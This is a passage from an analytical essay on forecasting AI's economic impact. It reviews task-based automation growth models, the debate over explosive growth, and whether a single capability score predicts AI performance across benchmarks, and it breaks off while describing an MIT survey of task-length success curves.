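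Computers' share of US business income supports the same conclusion. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, because computer prices fell faster than computer use grew. Software makes up about 2% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less at the lower σ they prefer.

Whether a machine does a job also depends on its cost. A robot that can wire a house won't change output if it costs more than an electrician. Costs are easier to measure than capability. Nobody knows whether hours of human work are the right unit for AI's abilities, but the US national accounts record wages, capital and output in dollars for about 60 industries over several decades.

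A model without a capability number can let machines improve at each task separately, which GATE cannot do. In the historical part of Jones and Tonetti's paper, machines can get better at painting cars without getting better at anything else.

### From Zeira to weak links

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira published an early model in which firms replace workers with machines one task at a time. In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks at which people have the advantage. These new tasks can offset automation, so workers' share of income need not fall. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the approach to AI in 2019 and included the automation of research. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

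In that model, machines never got better at a task after taking it over, and the modeller set the pace of automation in advance. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu let machines improve in a 2024 model and found that growth could stay steady for a long time. Automation raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, while better machines lower it by making their output cheaper. Charles Jones and Tonetti build on both models.

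### When a machine takes over a task

The figures below come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, unless another version is named. The newest version is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper that Jones and Tonetti published on 23 November 2026.

In the model, people or machines can do any task, and each has its own productivity at it:

output of task i = (machine productivity at i × machines used) + (labour productivity at i × workers used)

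Firms use a worker or a machine for a task, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and completes ten units of some task, at $3 each, while a machine that rents for $60 an hour completes 15 units, at $4 each. The firm keeps the worker until the machine can complete more than 20 units an hour or the wage rises above $40 an hour. Rising wages can therefore cause automation even if the machine never improves.

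When a task switches from workers to machines, both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later. If machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people, and wages and rents don't change, then ten years after the switch the machine does the task for about 30% less than a worker would.

The economy's output combines all the tasks, with σ set at 0.3. If output became infinite in every task but one, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti base the value of σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly give figures between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the figures also include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, which the model counts separately. Davidson's best guess was 0.67, so the economists' model has much stronger bottlenecks than his.

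### Seventy years of automation

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. In the US private business sector, it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. To find out how much of this growth came from machines, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that firms had automated in each decade, which no statistical agency collects.

The economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature instead of hiring research assistants. For each sector, the tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that existed in 1950 as well as today and that people could do, at least in principle. For car manufacturing, the instructions gave engine assembly, tire attachment and windshield installation as examples. The tool then estimated what percentage of each task firms had automated at ten-year intervals, and the economists averaged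 the answers, counting every task equally. For private business, the averages are 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share of the tasks fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that remain, and since every task is essential, this raises the measured productivity of labour. At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% a year raises it by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. In the data, it rose by 2.3% a year, which leaves about −0.1% a year for everything else, including people getting better at their tasks. Machines therefore have to account for all of the TFP growth. Their share of income averaged 35%, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap is at least 3 points in all six of the sectors studied, and 9.5 points in the computer industry.

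These gaps are minimums if the tasks that firms automated used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks they left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines. Tasks that people do slowly take a lot of labour, and firms are more likely to automate them. If firms had first automated the tasks that needed little labour, the gaps would be smaller.

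They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the same pace on the tasks they already did. TFP growth in private business would have been 87% lower. The products of those machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, compared with its actual 42%, and further improvements would have added very little to output. Freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced later TFP growth by 57% in car manufacturing, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in the computer industry.

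The share of growth attributed to automation depends heavily on what is counted. Switching a task to machines contributes zero by construction, and the 87% includes every later improvement in machines on the tasks that firms automated after 1950. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, which summarizes a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, puts the contribution at "around half".

### How much rests on the chatbot

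In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate the key "weak link" in their results. In the March version, if the true rate is half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and below zero in software. People and other sources then account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth.

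A modest error in the shares would be enough to halve the rate. Starting from 33% in 1950, half the rate would put the automated share at 64% in 2023 instead of 81%. The lower figure would be hard to rule out, because the answer depends on how finely the tool divides the work into tasks and on what counts as partly automated. The economists plan to repeat the exercise many times to get a margin of error. This will measure how consistent the chatbot's answers are, but consistent answers about 1957 could still be wrong.

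The value of σ matters less. When σ is 0.1, the gap in private business is 2.2 points, and freezing automation would have reduced TFP growth by 57%. When σ is 0.5, the gap is 6.2 points, and TFP would have fallen if automation had been frozen.

Jones and Tonetti's model includes only tasks that existed in 1950. It treats newer work as a new way to do an old task, such as tilling soil with a satellite-guided tractor. They reason that if every task is essential, adding tasks could easily lower output. The restriction keeps the model simple, but it leaves out the new work that keeps people employed in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

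### Two simulations of the future

To make forecasts, the economists need a rule for how machines improve, and that rule again relies on a single number, the stock of ideas. As the stock grows, machines become more productive on every task by the same proportion, while a fixed curve ranks the tasks by how well they suit machines. The stock covers all the economy's knowledge and isn't a measure of AI, but it plays much the same role as effective compute does in GATE.

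The model is a loop in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of output pays for research that produces more ideas. Research also gets harder, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers, one that continues the pattern of private business since 1950 and one in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

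| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial automation rate of the remaining human tasks | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Result | income per person 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

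The equations no longer describe anything real once income becomes infinite, but the date when that happens shows when growth would become explosive. Each simulation has three variants: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If AI continues past patterns, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first variant and slows in the second to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. In the computer-industry simulation, permanent human tasks prevent the explosion.

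The 2060 date is probably too early even if the simulation's model is right. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but the American economy has grown more slowly than that on average since then. If the whole economy began today to behave like the computer industry, the same 40-year path would end in the mid-2060s.

Whether growth explodes depends on a quantity called Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. It is roughly

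Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

With 0.5% for people, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, the model's full formula gives a Φ of 0.95, close to 1. When Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a fixed rate. For 0.95 that rate is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get near it. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1, and the computer-industry figures give a Φ of about 2.

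The historical data therefore put the economy almost exactly on the boundary. By the rough formula, an automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would cross it. If the automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, Φ falls to between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on how much of the unexplained growth is credited to people, and long-run growth is then between about 1% and 3% a year. So a plausible error in one chatbot estimate could move the long-run forecast from ordinary growth to an explosion. The forecast for the next few decades varies much less, because all the paths start from the same slow rate.

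The numbers also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more and income in 2060 at 19% above trend. In his slides of 1 May 2026, Jones renames the computer-industry case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and makes it faster. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that growth in 2040 is now 13% and that σ is 0.2 in the later draft.

The November version appears to keep that lower σ. Neely (2026) reports in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* that, in this version, making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive adds less than 1% to output, while making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68% on impact. The standard formula gives the same 68% loss at σ = 0.2 and a 39% loss at σ = 0.3. By the March method, a σ of 0.2 would reduce the gap in private business to about 2.9 points, so this change alone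 has little effect on the historical findings.

### Acemoglu's ten years

Acemoglu's estimate of May 2024 uses tasks more simply, multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on them. This product approximates the gain in TFP, by a standard result in economics. 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, gives his result as at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year. The estimate depends only on the product, so 5% of tasks done 13% more cheaply would give about the same result.

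The method suits a short period and small changes. It doesn't let output feed back into research or AI's share of the tasks grow as AI improves, so the forecaster has to decide at the start how far AI will get in ten years. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year, about ten times his estimate. Without a capability number, the guess about capability goes into the share of tasks, where a reader can at least see it and argue about it.

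Acemoglu's estimate and the continuation scenario both show small gains in output, but for different reasons. Acemoglu expects AI to do few tasks profitably within the decade. In the model with weak links, output rises slowly even though AI can do a great deal, because the tasks left to people limit it.

### Restrepo's supplementary work

Restrepo questions whether the work left to people limits growth at all. He defines bottleneck tasks as those that must expand or become ever more valuable for output to grow without limit. All other work is supplementary, meaning that it adds to output but the rest of the economy can grow without it.

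For example, suppose an economy produces food and live theatre, and its total output is the sum of their values. Food production needs energy, machines and transport, and a shortage of any of these stops it from growing. If the number of actors never changes, theatre stops growing, but food production can still rise a thousandfold. Theatre is supplementary, so it can stay human forever without slowing growth in the rest of the economy.

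In Restrepo's model of an economy where AI can do all work, the growing supply of computing power eventually automates every bottleneck. People still have jobs and may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages then depend on what it would cost to do that work with computers, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Jones and Tonetti's production function keeps σ below 1 throughout, which makes every group of tasks a bottleneck and leaves no room for supplementary work. If 3% of tasks stay human permanently, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades are caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Rewiring looks like a bottleneck, since factories and data centres need it, but sport almost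 certainly isn't one. A forecaster who expects some work to stay human can't draw a conclusion about growth without saying which kind it is.

### Is the past the right guide?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the January version as a measure of past automation but doubts it will change any AI optimist's mind, because little in the model is specific to AI. He argues that companies will aim research at whichever tasks hold them back, whereas the model assumes ideas improve machines equally at all tasks. The model also has only one kind of idea, so it leaves out AI that improves AI. Finally, it omits the possibility that AI acts as an additional workforce that grows with investment, which would directly relieve the labour shortage.

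Coey also doubts that the research process will stay the same. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that new ideas don't get harder to find as quickly. In the model, if each doubling of the stock of ideas required four times as much research instead of eight, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. But with growth starting at 2%, Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the date of the explosion, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), puts it more than a century away, so easier research changes the distant future much more than the next thirty years. The formula doesn't seem to overstate the delay, since in the computer-industry case it gives 23 years where the full simulation takes about 40.

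Bayesian Investor concentrates on how fast machines take over tasks, which matters more for the next few decades. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. He thinks past automation is a poor guide because each earlier machine did only one kind of job, and that the paper's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the change. He expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks the model would give similar results if he put in his own assumptions. Once people no longer do the bottleneck tasks, he expects things like energy to limit growth. He concedes that dementia care or sport might stay human, but doesn't think growth depends on them, which is close to Restrepo's distinction.

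That position requires a very sharp break from past rates of automation. By ChatGPT's figures, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Reducing that to 1% by 2030 would mean automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year, around 20 times the average rate since 1950 and eight times the computer industry's. The evidence offered is METR's time horizon and other benchmarks of cognitive work, and there is much less evidence that the trend extends to physical work. However, in the paper's own data, the automation rate rose substantially in software, the sector closest to what AI does best.

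Version 0.4 came out 18 days after Coey's post and included the computer-industry scenario, which the January introduction doesn't mention. Jones and Tonetti don't cite Coey, but the scenario answers part of his objection, because it drops the assumption that the future will resemble the average of the past. They regard the two simulations as extremes and think the real path is probably a mixture. The fast extreme is also calibrated to history, using the fastest industry on record, and is still slow to people who expect AI to automate most work within ten years.

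Jones answers the argument that AI is different by saying that earlier technologies looked different too. Electricity, engines and the internet each spread through the whole economy, and growth stayed at 2%, though perhaps it would have slowed without them. He also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that proved the idea. Even so, he believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which had approached him after he finished writing the essay, according to an author's note in a Chinese translation, 冷眸 (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*.

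Other economists accept rapid progress in AI and still expect moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push growth to between 10% and 15% a year.

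The steady 2% growth rate is weaker evidence against a future increase than it looks. In an earlier report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson argued that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out an increase, because nobody understands well why growth was steady. No earlier technology could do all the work of production, so past growth doesn't show what happens when the last bottleneck is removed. The two camps largely agree on what would happen then. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production completely would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines take over every task.

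## Does one number predict performance across different tasks?

Forecasts built on effective compute or a time horizon assume that AI's abilities at different kinds of work improve together. In Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation, by contrast, a machine can improve only at its own task.

A single number can predict performance across different tasks even if AI isn't equally good at all of them, as long as the tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every system. A system that can do a hard task can then also do the easier ones. Researchers test this by collecting many AI models' scores on many benchmarks and checking how much of the pattern in those scores they can reproduce with one number per model.

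### One score for each of 179 models

The most direct attempt comes from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. They predict the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these capability scores, on a different scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

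The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They chose the values of C, D and α that best fit the scores. The formula doesn't include dates or compute, so the steady rise they found in the best models, about 0.55 units a year, comes from the scores alone. When they repeated the fit with random sets of benchmarks left out, the rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64.

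On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single number explains on average 71% of the variation between models, and on those with more than 40 it explains 81%. It also predicts METR's time horizon, a measure outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 60% of the models to fit a line from the single number to the logarithm of the time horizon, and found that it explained 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, did worse than guessing the average, although METR's tasks are also software tasks.

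But the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google more for images.

They also describe an Epoch AI analysis by Greg Burnham of essentially the same data. Burnham found that two numbers explain most of the variation. One is close to the general score. The other, which he called "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

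### How much a first component explains

Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models (the first component), then a second that explains the most of what remains. If all the scores depended on one ability, the first component would explain nearly all the variation. Factor analysis is similar, but it first separates out the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark.

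Several studies have found that a single component explains most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 open models and found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In psychological tests of people, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%, so by this measure a single dimension accounts for more of the variation among AI models than among people.

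Ruan and colleagues also found support for effective compute. Within each family of models trained by the same recipe, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and each family had its own line, as forecasters assume when they multiply compute by a software efficiency. But the paper's equations give each family a separate efficiency for each capability. A family trained mainly on code may gain more programming ability from a given amount of compute, and less of everything else, than a family trained on general text, in which case one efficiency multiplier can't describe both.

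A small second component can also matter a great deal for a particular forecast. Suppose the standard deviation of general ability across models is three times that of programming ability. General ability then accounts for 90% of the variance. But if a job depends three times as heavily on programming as on general ability, the two contribute equally to differences in performance on it. Ruan and colleagues found something similar when they predicted how well models carry out multi-step tasks on their own, because their predictions depended mainly on programming ability. AI research probably depends on coding more than most work does, so a component that explains little of the variance across benchmarks may still matter a lot for the forecasts most important to AI developers.

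### Scores that rise together

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone produces a large first principal component. Suppose five abilities are unrelated, but each improves by one unit a year, and models vary randomly around each trend with a standard deviation of 0.3. Among models released evenly over three years, the correlation between any two abilities is 0.89, and the first component explains 91% of the variance. Among models released within the same six months, the correlation is 0.19 and the first component explains 35%.

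A first component that explains 90% of the variance across several years of models is therefore weak evidence of a shared ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that figure for 19 models on five benchmarks, then removed the time trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So part of the common factor came from differences in release date, but most of it remained after the adjustment.

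Model size, like time, raises the correlations between tasks, because developers release small and large models side by side and the large ones do better on most tests. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

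Kearns also found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Once his model took account of size, he found two factors, which explained 41% and 36%. That model also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, and a version with the curve but no adjustment for size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. The number of abilities therefore depended on the assumed shape of the curve, which weakens this result as evidence against a single number. The drop in correlation is better evidence about size.

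How much this matters to a forecaster depends on why scores rise. If more compute and better general methods improve every ability, a single number will keep predicting performance across tasks for as long as those methods and compute drive progress, even if the abilities are separate. It will fail when developers find ways to improve some abilities but not others. Forecasters can't tell from past correlations when that will happen.

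### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that it has. He grouped the models by release date and analysed each group separately, which removes most of the effect of time.

| Models released | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
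| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

The percentages are the first component's share of the variance. He attributes the peak to a period when every company was training larger models in much the same way. The fall came as companies specialised, especially once they released reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering.

The 64% is hardly evidence, because with only four models, some weighted average will fit the differences fairly well whatever the scores are. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test this group and calls its second component a descriptive observation. In the groups he could test, no second component exceeded what chance would produce.

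The fall from 92% to 77% is better supported, since random scores for seven models on five benchmarks would rarely give more than 58%. But those tests show only that a common factor exists in each period, not that it shrank between them. Krakauer does find a significant change in early 2024 in a series that adds one model at a time. But each value in that series shares nearly all its data with the one before, and he warns that this test does not separate the trend from a change in structure.

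A simpler explanation is the ceiling on benchmark scores. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Once most models score near the maximum on a test, the remaining differences come largely from luck and errors in the questions, so they correlate poorly with other measures.

The ceiling on benchmark scores can make one ability look like two. Suppose four models have capabilities of 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 in Ho and colleagues' formula, with α set at 3. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1.2, they score 65%, 86%, 95% and 99%. On a hard one with a difficulty of 2.4, they score 5%, 14%, 35% and 65%. Each model's scores depend on a single capability number, yet the correlation between the benchmarks is only 0.84, because the weaker models differ mainly on the easy test and the stronger ones on the hard test. Krakauer's second component separates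 GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs) from MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). He interprets this as a difference between carrying out procedures and reasoning, but the first two benchmarks are also easier than the other two.

Krakauer finds further evidence of specialisation in the residuals left after subtracting the first component. Their correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. However, the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's residuals must sum to roughly zero. Five quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25 even without a trade-off. The average therefore only reflects the subtraction, though individual pairs may still be informative, since MATH and GPQA Diamond remain positively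 correlated (0.59).

These results do not show that the common factor is stable. Krakauer's data end in December 2025 and include only four models from the reasoning period with scores on all four benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues' comparison stops at about GPT-5.1. Reasoning models may have made the abilities diverge, but these data are too limited to show it.

### What benchmarks leave out

A statistical analysis can only find abilities that the benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are often unrealistic and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Epoch AI also evaluates models on its own benchmarks only if those benchmarks are easy to run. This favours questions with short, checkable answers over work such as managing a project or persuading a customer, so an index of such tests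 could be a poor predictor of economic effects even if it predicts scores on new tests very well.

The choice of tests can also change the result. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, to his five benchmarks, the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to about 62%. Only nine models had scores on all six, so some of the drop may come from the smaller group. Still, scores on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval were almost uncorrelated (0.04), which suggests that knowing difficult facts and writing short programs may be separate abilities.

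Haznitrama and colleagues suspect that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so they adapted three psychological tests to measure other abilities. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Across ten recent models, the average on the new tests correlated strongly with the average on ordinary benchmarks (0.86), but scores on the image version of Raven's matrices hardly correlated with the benchmark average (0.09). In another test, models had to search boxes for hidden tokens without returning to boxes they had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as an image and 0.99 when it also got a description in words, although the words added no information. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but a model that does much worse when the same problem is shown only as an image has uneven abilities that text benchmarks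 can't detect.

Tasks that no system can do yet are missing for a different reason. Every model scores zero on them, so the scores don't vary and the tasks have no influence on any component. These analyses therefore describe tasks that some models can do and others can't. They contain no information about the hardest tenth of the work, which determines the date of full automation.

### Uneven profiles and changing profiles

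A single number can still predict performance across tasks when AI systems have uneven abilities, as long as they are all uneven in the same way. Suppose writing code, reviewing contracts and reading engineering diagrams each require a score of 60.

| System | Code | Contracts | Diagrams | Average | Jobs it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | Code |
| Newer, same profile | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 | Code, contracts |
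| Newer, different profile | 60 | 45 | 75 | 60 | Code, diagrams |

The first two systems score 40 points higher on code than on diagrams. A forecaster who knows this can still use the average to predict which jobs AI will take over and when. AI takes over code when the average reaches 40, contracts at 60 and diagrams at 80. The uneven scores only mean that AI takes over these jobs at different times.

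The third system has the same average as the second, but each can do something the other can't, so no single scale can rank them. The schedule also fails, because if a company can use both systems, AI does all three jobs when the best average is still 60, well before the schedule predicts. Specialisation among developers can therefore bring automation forward, because customers can choose the best system for each job. It can also delay automation if every developer concentrates on the same few abilities and neglects the rest.

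A forecaster needs to know whether the profile stays the same from one system to the next. In August, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compared six AI systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They began with 18 abilities, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people, and had two AI models rate how much of each ability about 19,500 benchmark questions require, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand it could handle for each ability.

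The systems varied more across abilities than across model families. So AI was uneven, but different companies' systems were uneven in much the same way, which supports using one number at present. This is what one would expect if developers use similar methods and data.

This is the best evidence for a shared profile, but it has limits. It compares systems at about the same time, so it can't show whether the profile will change with the next training method. Few of the benchmark questions are very demanding. None reached the top level on any ability, and only a small share reached level 4. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities, prospective memory (remembering to do something later) and attention, because the two AI raters disagreed about which questions needed them. They then combined the other 16 into eight, because questions that demand one ability tend to demand others. Two abilities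 that always appear together in the questions look like one ability, even if a real job would require one without the other.

They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to customer service, and found that most activities draw on a similar core of abilities. If that is right, a general improvement in AI should reach many occupations at once. But the list covers only cognitive abilities, not physical strength or dexterity, so warehouse work and administration will look more alike on it than they are.

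A model with several abilities must also specify how they combine within a task. Suppose a system's reasoning is three points above what a task requires and its memory is one point below. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the average margin is +1, and the formula that Prunty and colleagues use gives a 73% chance of success. If the weakest ability determines the result, the margin is −1 and the chance is 27%. To rate how well a system suits a workplace activity, Prunty and colleagues use a geometric mean, which corresponds to σ = 1 in the growth models. They describe these ratings as a way to choose tasks for a trial, not as probabilities of success.

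### Models with more than one capability

The AI Futures Model treats research taste and coding as separate abilities but ties both to effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) separate a narrow ability at AI research from a broad ability at the economy's other work. In their model, AI research could accelerate without the economy also accelerating, which cannot happen in GATE.

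Whether the economy follows depends on how much of the faster progress carries over to broad ability. Suppose the economy needs seven years' worth of progress in broad ability, measured at today's pace. Suppose also that AI speeds up research on narrow ability after the first year, and that some share of the extra speed carries over to broad ability. The table shows how many years the needed progress then takes.

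| Share of the extra speed that reaches broad ability | Research speed doubles every year | Research speed doubles once, then stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The top row is the single-number forecast. If research keeps accelerating, even a spillover of 20% delays the economy by little more than a year, because a small share of an enormous speedup is still large. If the speedup levels off, the same spillover delays it by two years and removes most of the benefit. The difference between narrow and broad ability therefore matters to a forecaster who expects a moderate speedup, but it matters fairly little to one who expects an explosion in AI research, unless the spillover is close to zero.

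Research keeps accelerating only if AI raises research productivity faster than improvements get harder. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity would have to rise by about 15% for each point on a capability index to sustain the acceleration, and that it rises by about 9%. If each point takes 15% more research than the last, AI makes research 9% more productive per point, and staff and computing power are fixed, each point takes 5.5% longer than the one before. After about 13 points, progress has slowed to half its original speed. If AI instead made research 20% more productive per point, each point would take 4% less time than the last, and progress would keep accelerating.

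The gap between 9% and 15% is not wide, given the quality of the evidence. Estimates of today's uplift differ widely, and an estimate of the gain per point can hardly be more certain than they are.

The unit is also a problem, because an index that pools many benchmarks measures general ability, while productivity in AI research depends on narrow ability. The figure of 9% per point applies to systems whose narrow and general abilities have risen in a particular proportion. If a company trained its models specifically for research and gained 1.6 points of narrow ability with the effort that now yields one general point, the productivity gain would be 15% instead of 9%, even if the relationship between narrow ability and productivity stayed the same. The calibration therefore partly relies on the single number that the model was meant to replace.

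Productivity may also not rise by a fixed percentage per index point. Under Amdahl's law, automating another tenth of research raises productivity far more late in the schedule than early on. If each point automates a similar share of the work, an estimate from early in the schedule will be too low later. If the last research tasks are much harder than the rest, each later point will automate less of the work, and the estimate could be too high.

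## Do tasks become automatable in waves or all together?

Forecasters who agree on how fast AI is improving can still expect it to affect workers quite differently, depending on how steeply they think AI's success rate falls as tasks get harder. Most of the evidence measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, as METR's time horizon does.

If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, AI does almost all short tasks, fails almost all long ones, and is unreliable only in a narrow band between them. A modest improvement then lets AI succeed at the tasks in that band, while its performance on other tasks hardly changes. If the rate falls slowly, the same improvement makes AI slightly better at tasks of all lengths.

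The table shows an AI whose 50% time horizon rises from 10 hours to 100. The steep curve has roughly the slope METR measured on software tasks, and the flat curve has the slope found in a large survey of office and other text-based work.

| Time people need | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | 99.8% | 63% | 69% |
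| 1 hour | 88% | 98% | 57% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 88% | 50% | 57% |
| 100 hours | 12% | 50% | 43% | 50% |

Success on the two longest tasks rises by 38 percentage points on the steep curve, while no task gains more than seven points on the flat curve.

Researchers measure these slopes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.41, 70% has 0.85 and 90% has 2.20. For each tenfold increase in task length, the steep curve falls by 2.0 log-odds and the flat one by 0.27.

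### The MIT survey

The flat slope comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the MIT FutureTech research group. The paper calls the two pictures waves and tides, and concludes that AI progress on text-based work looks like a tide.

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 judged whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time on each of 18,786 tasks, and the researchers kept the 63% that passed. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed to complete them. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

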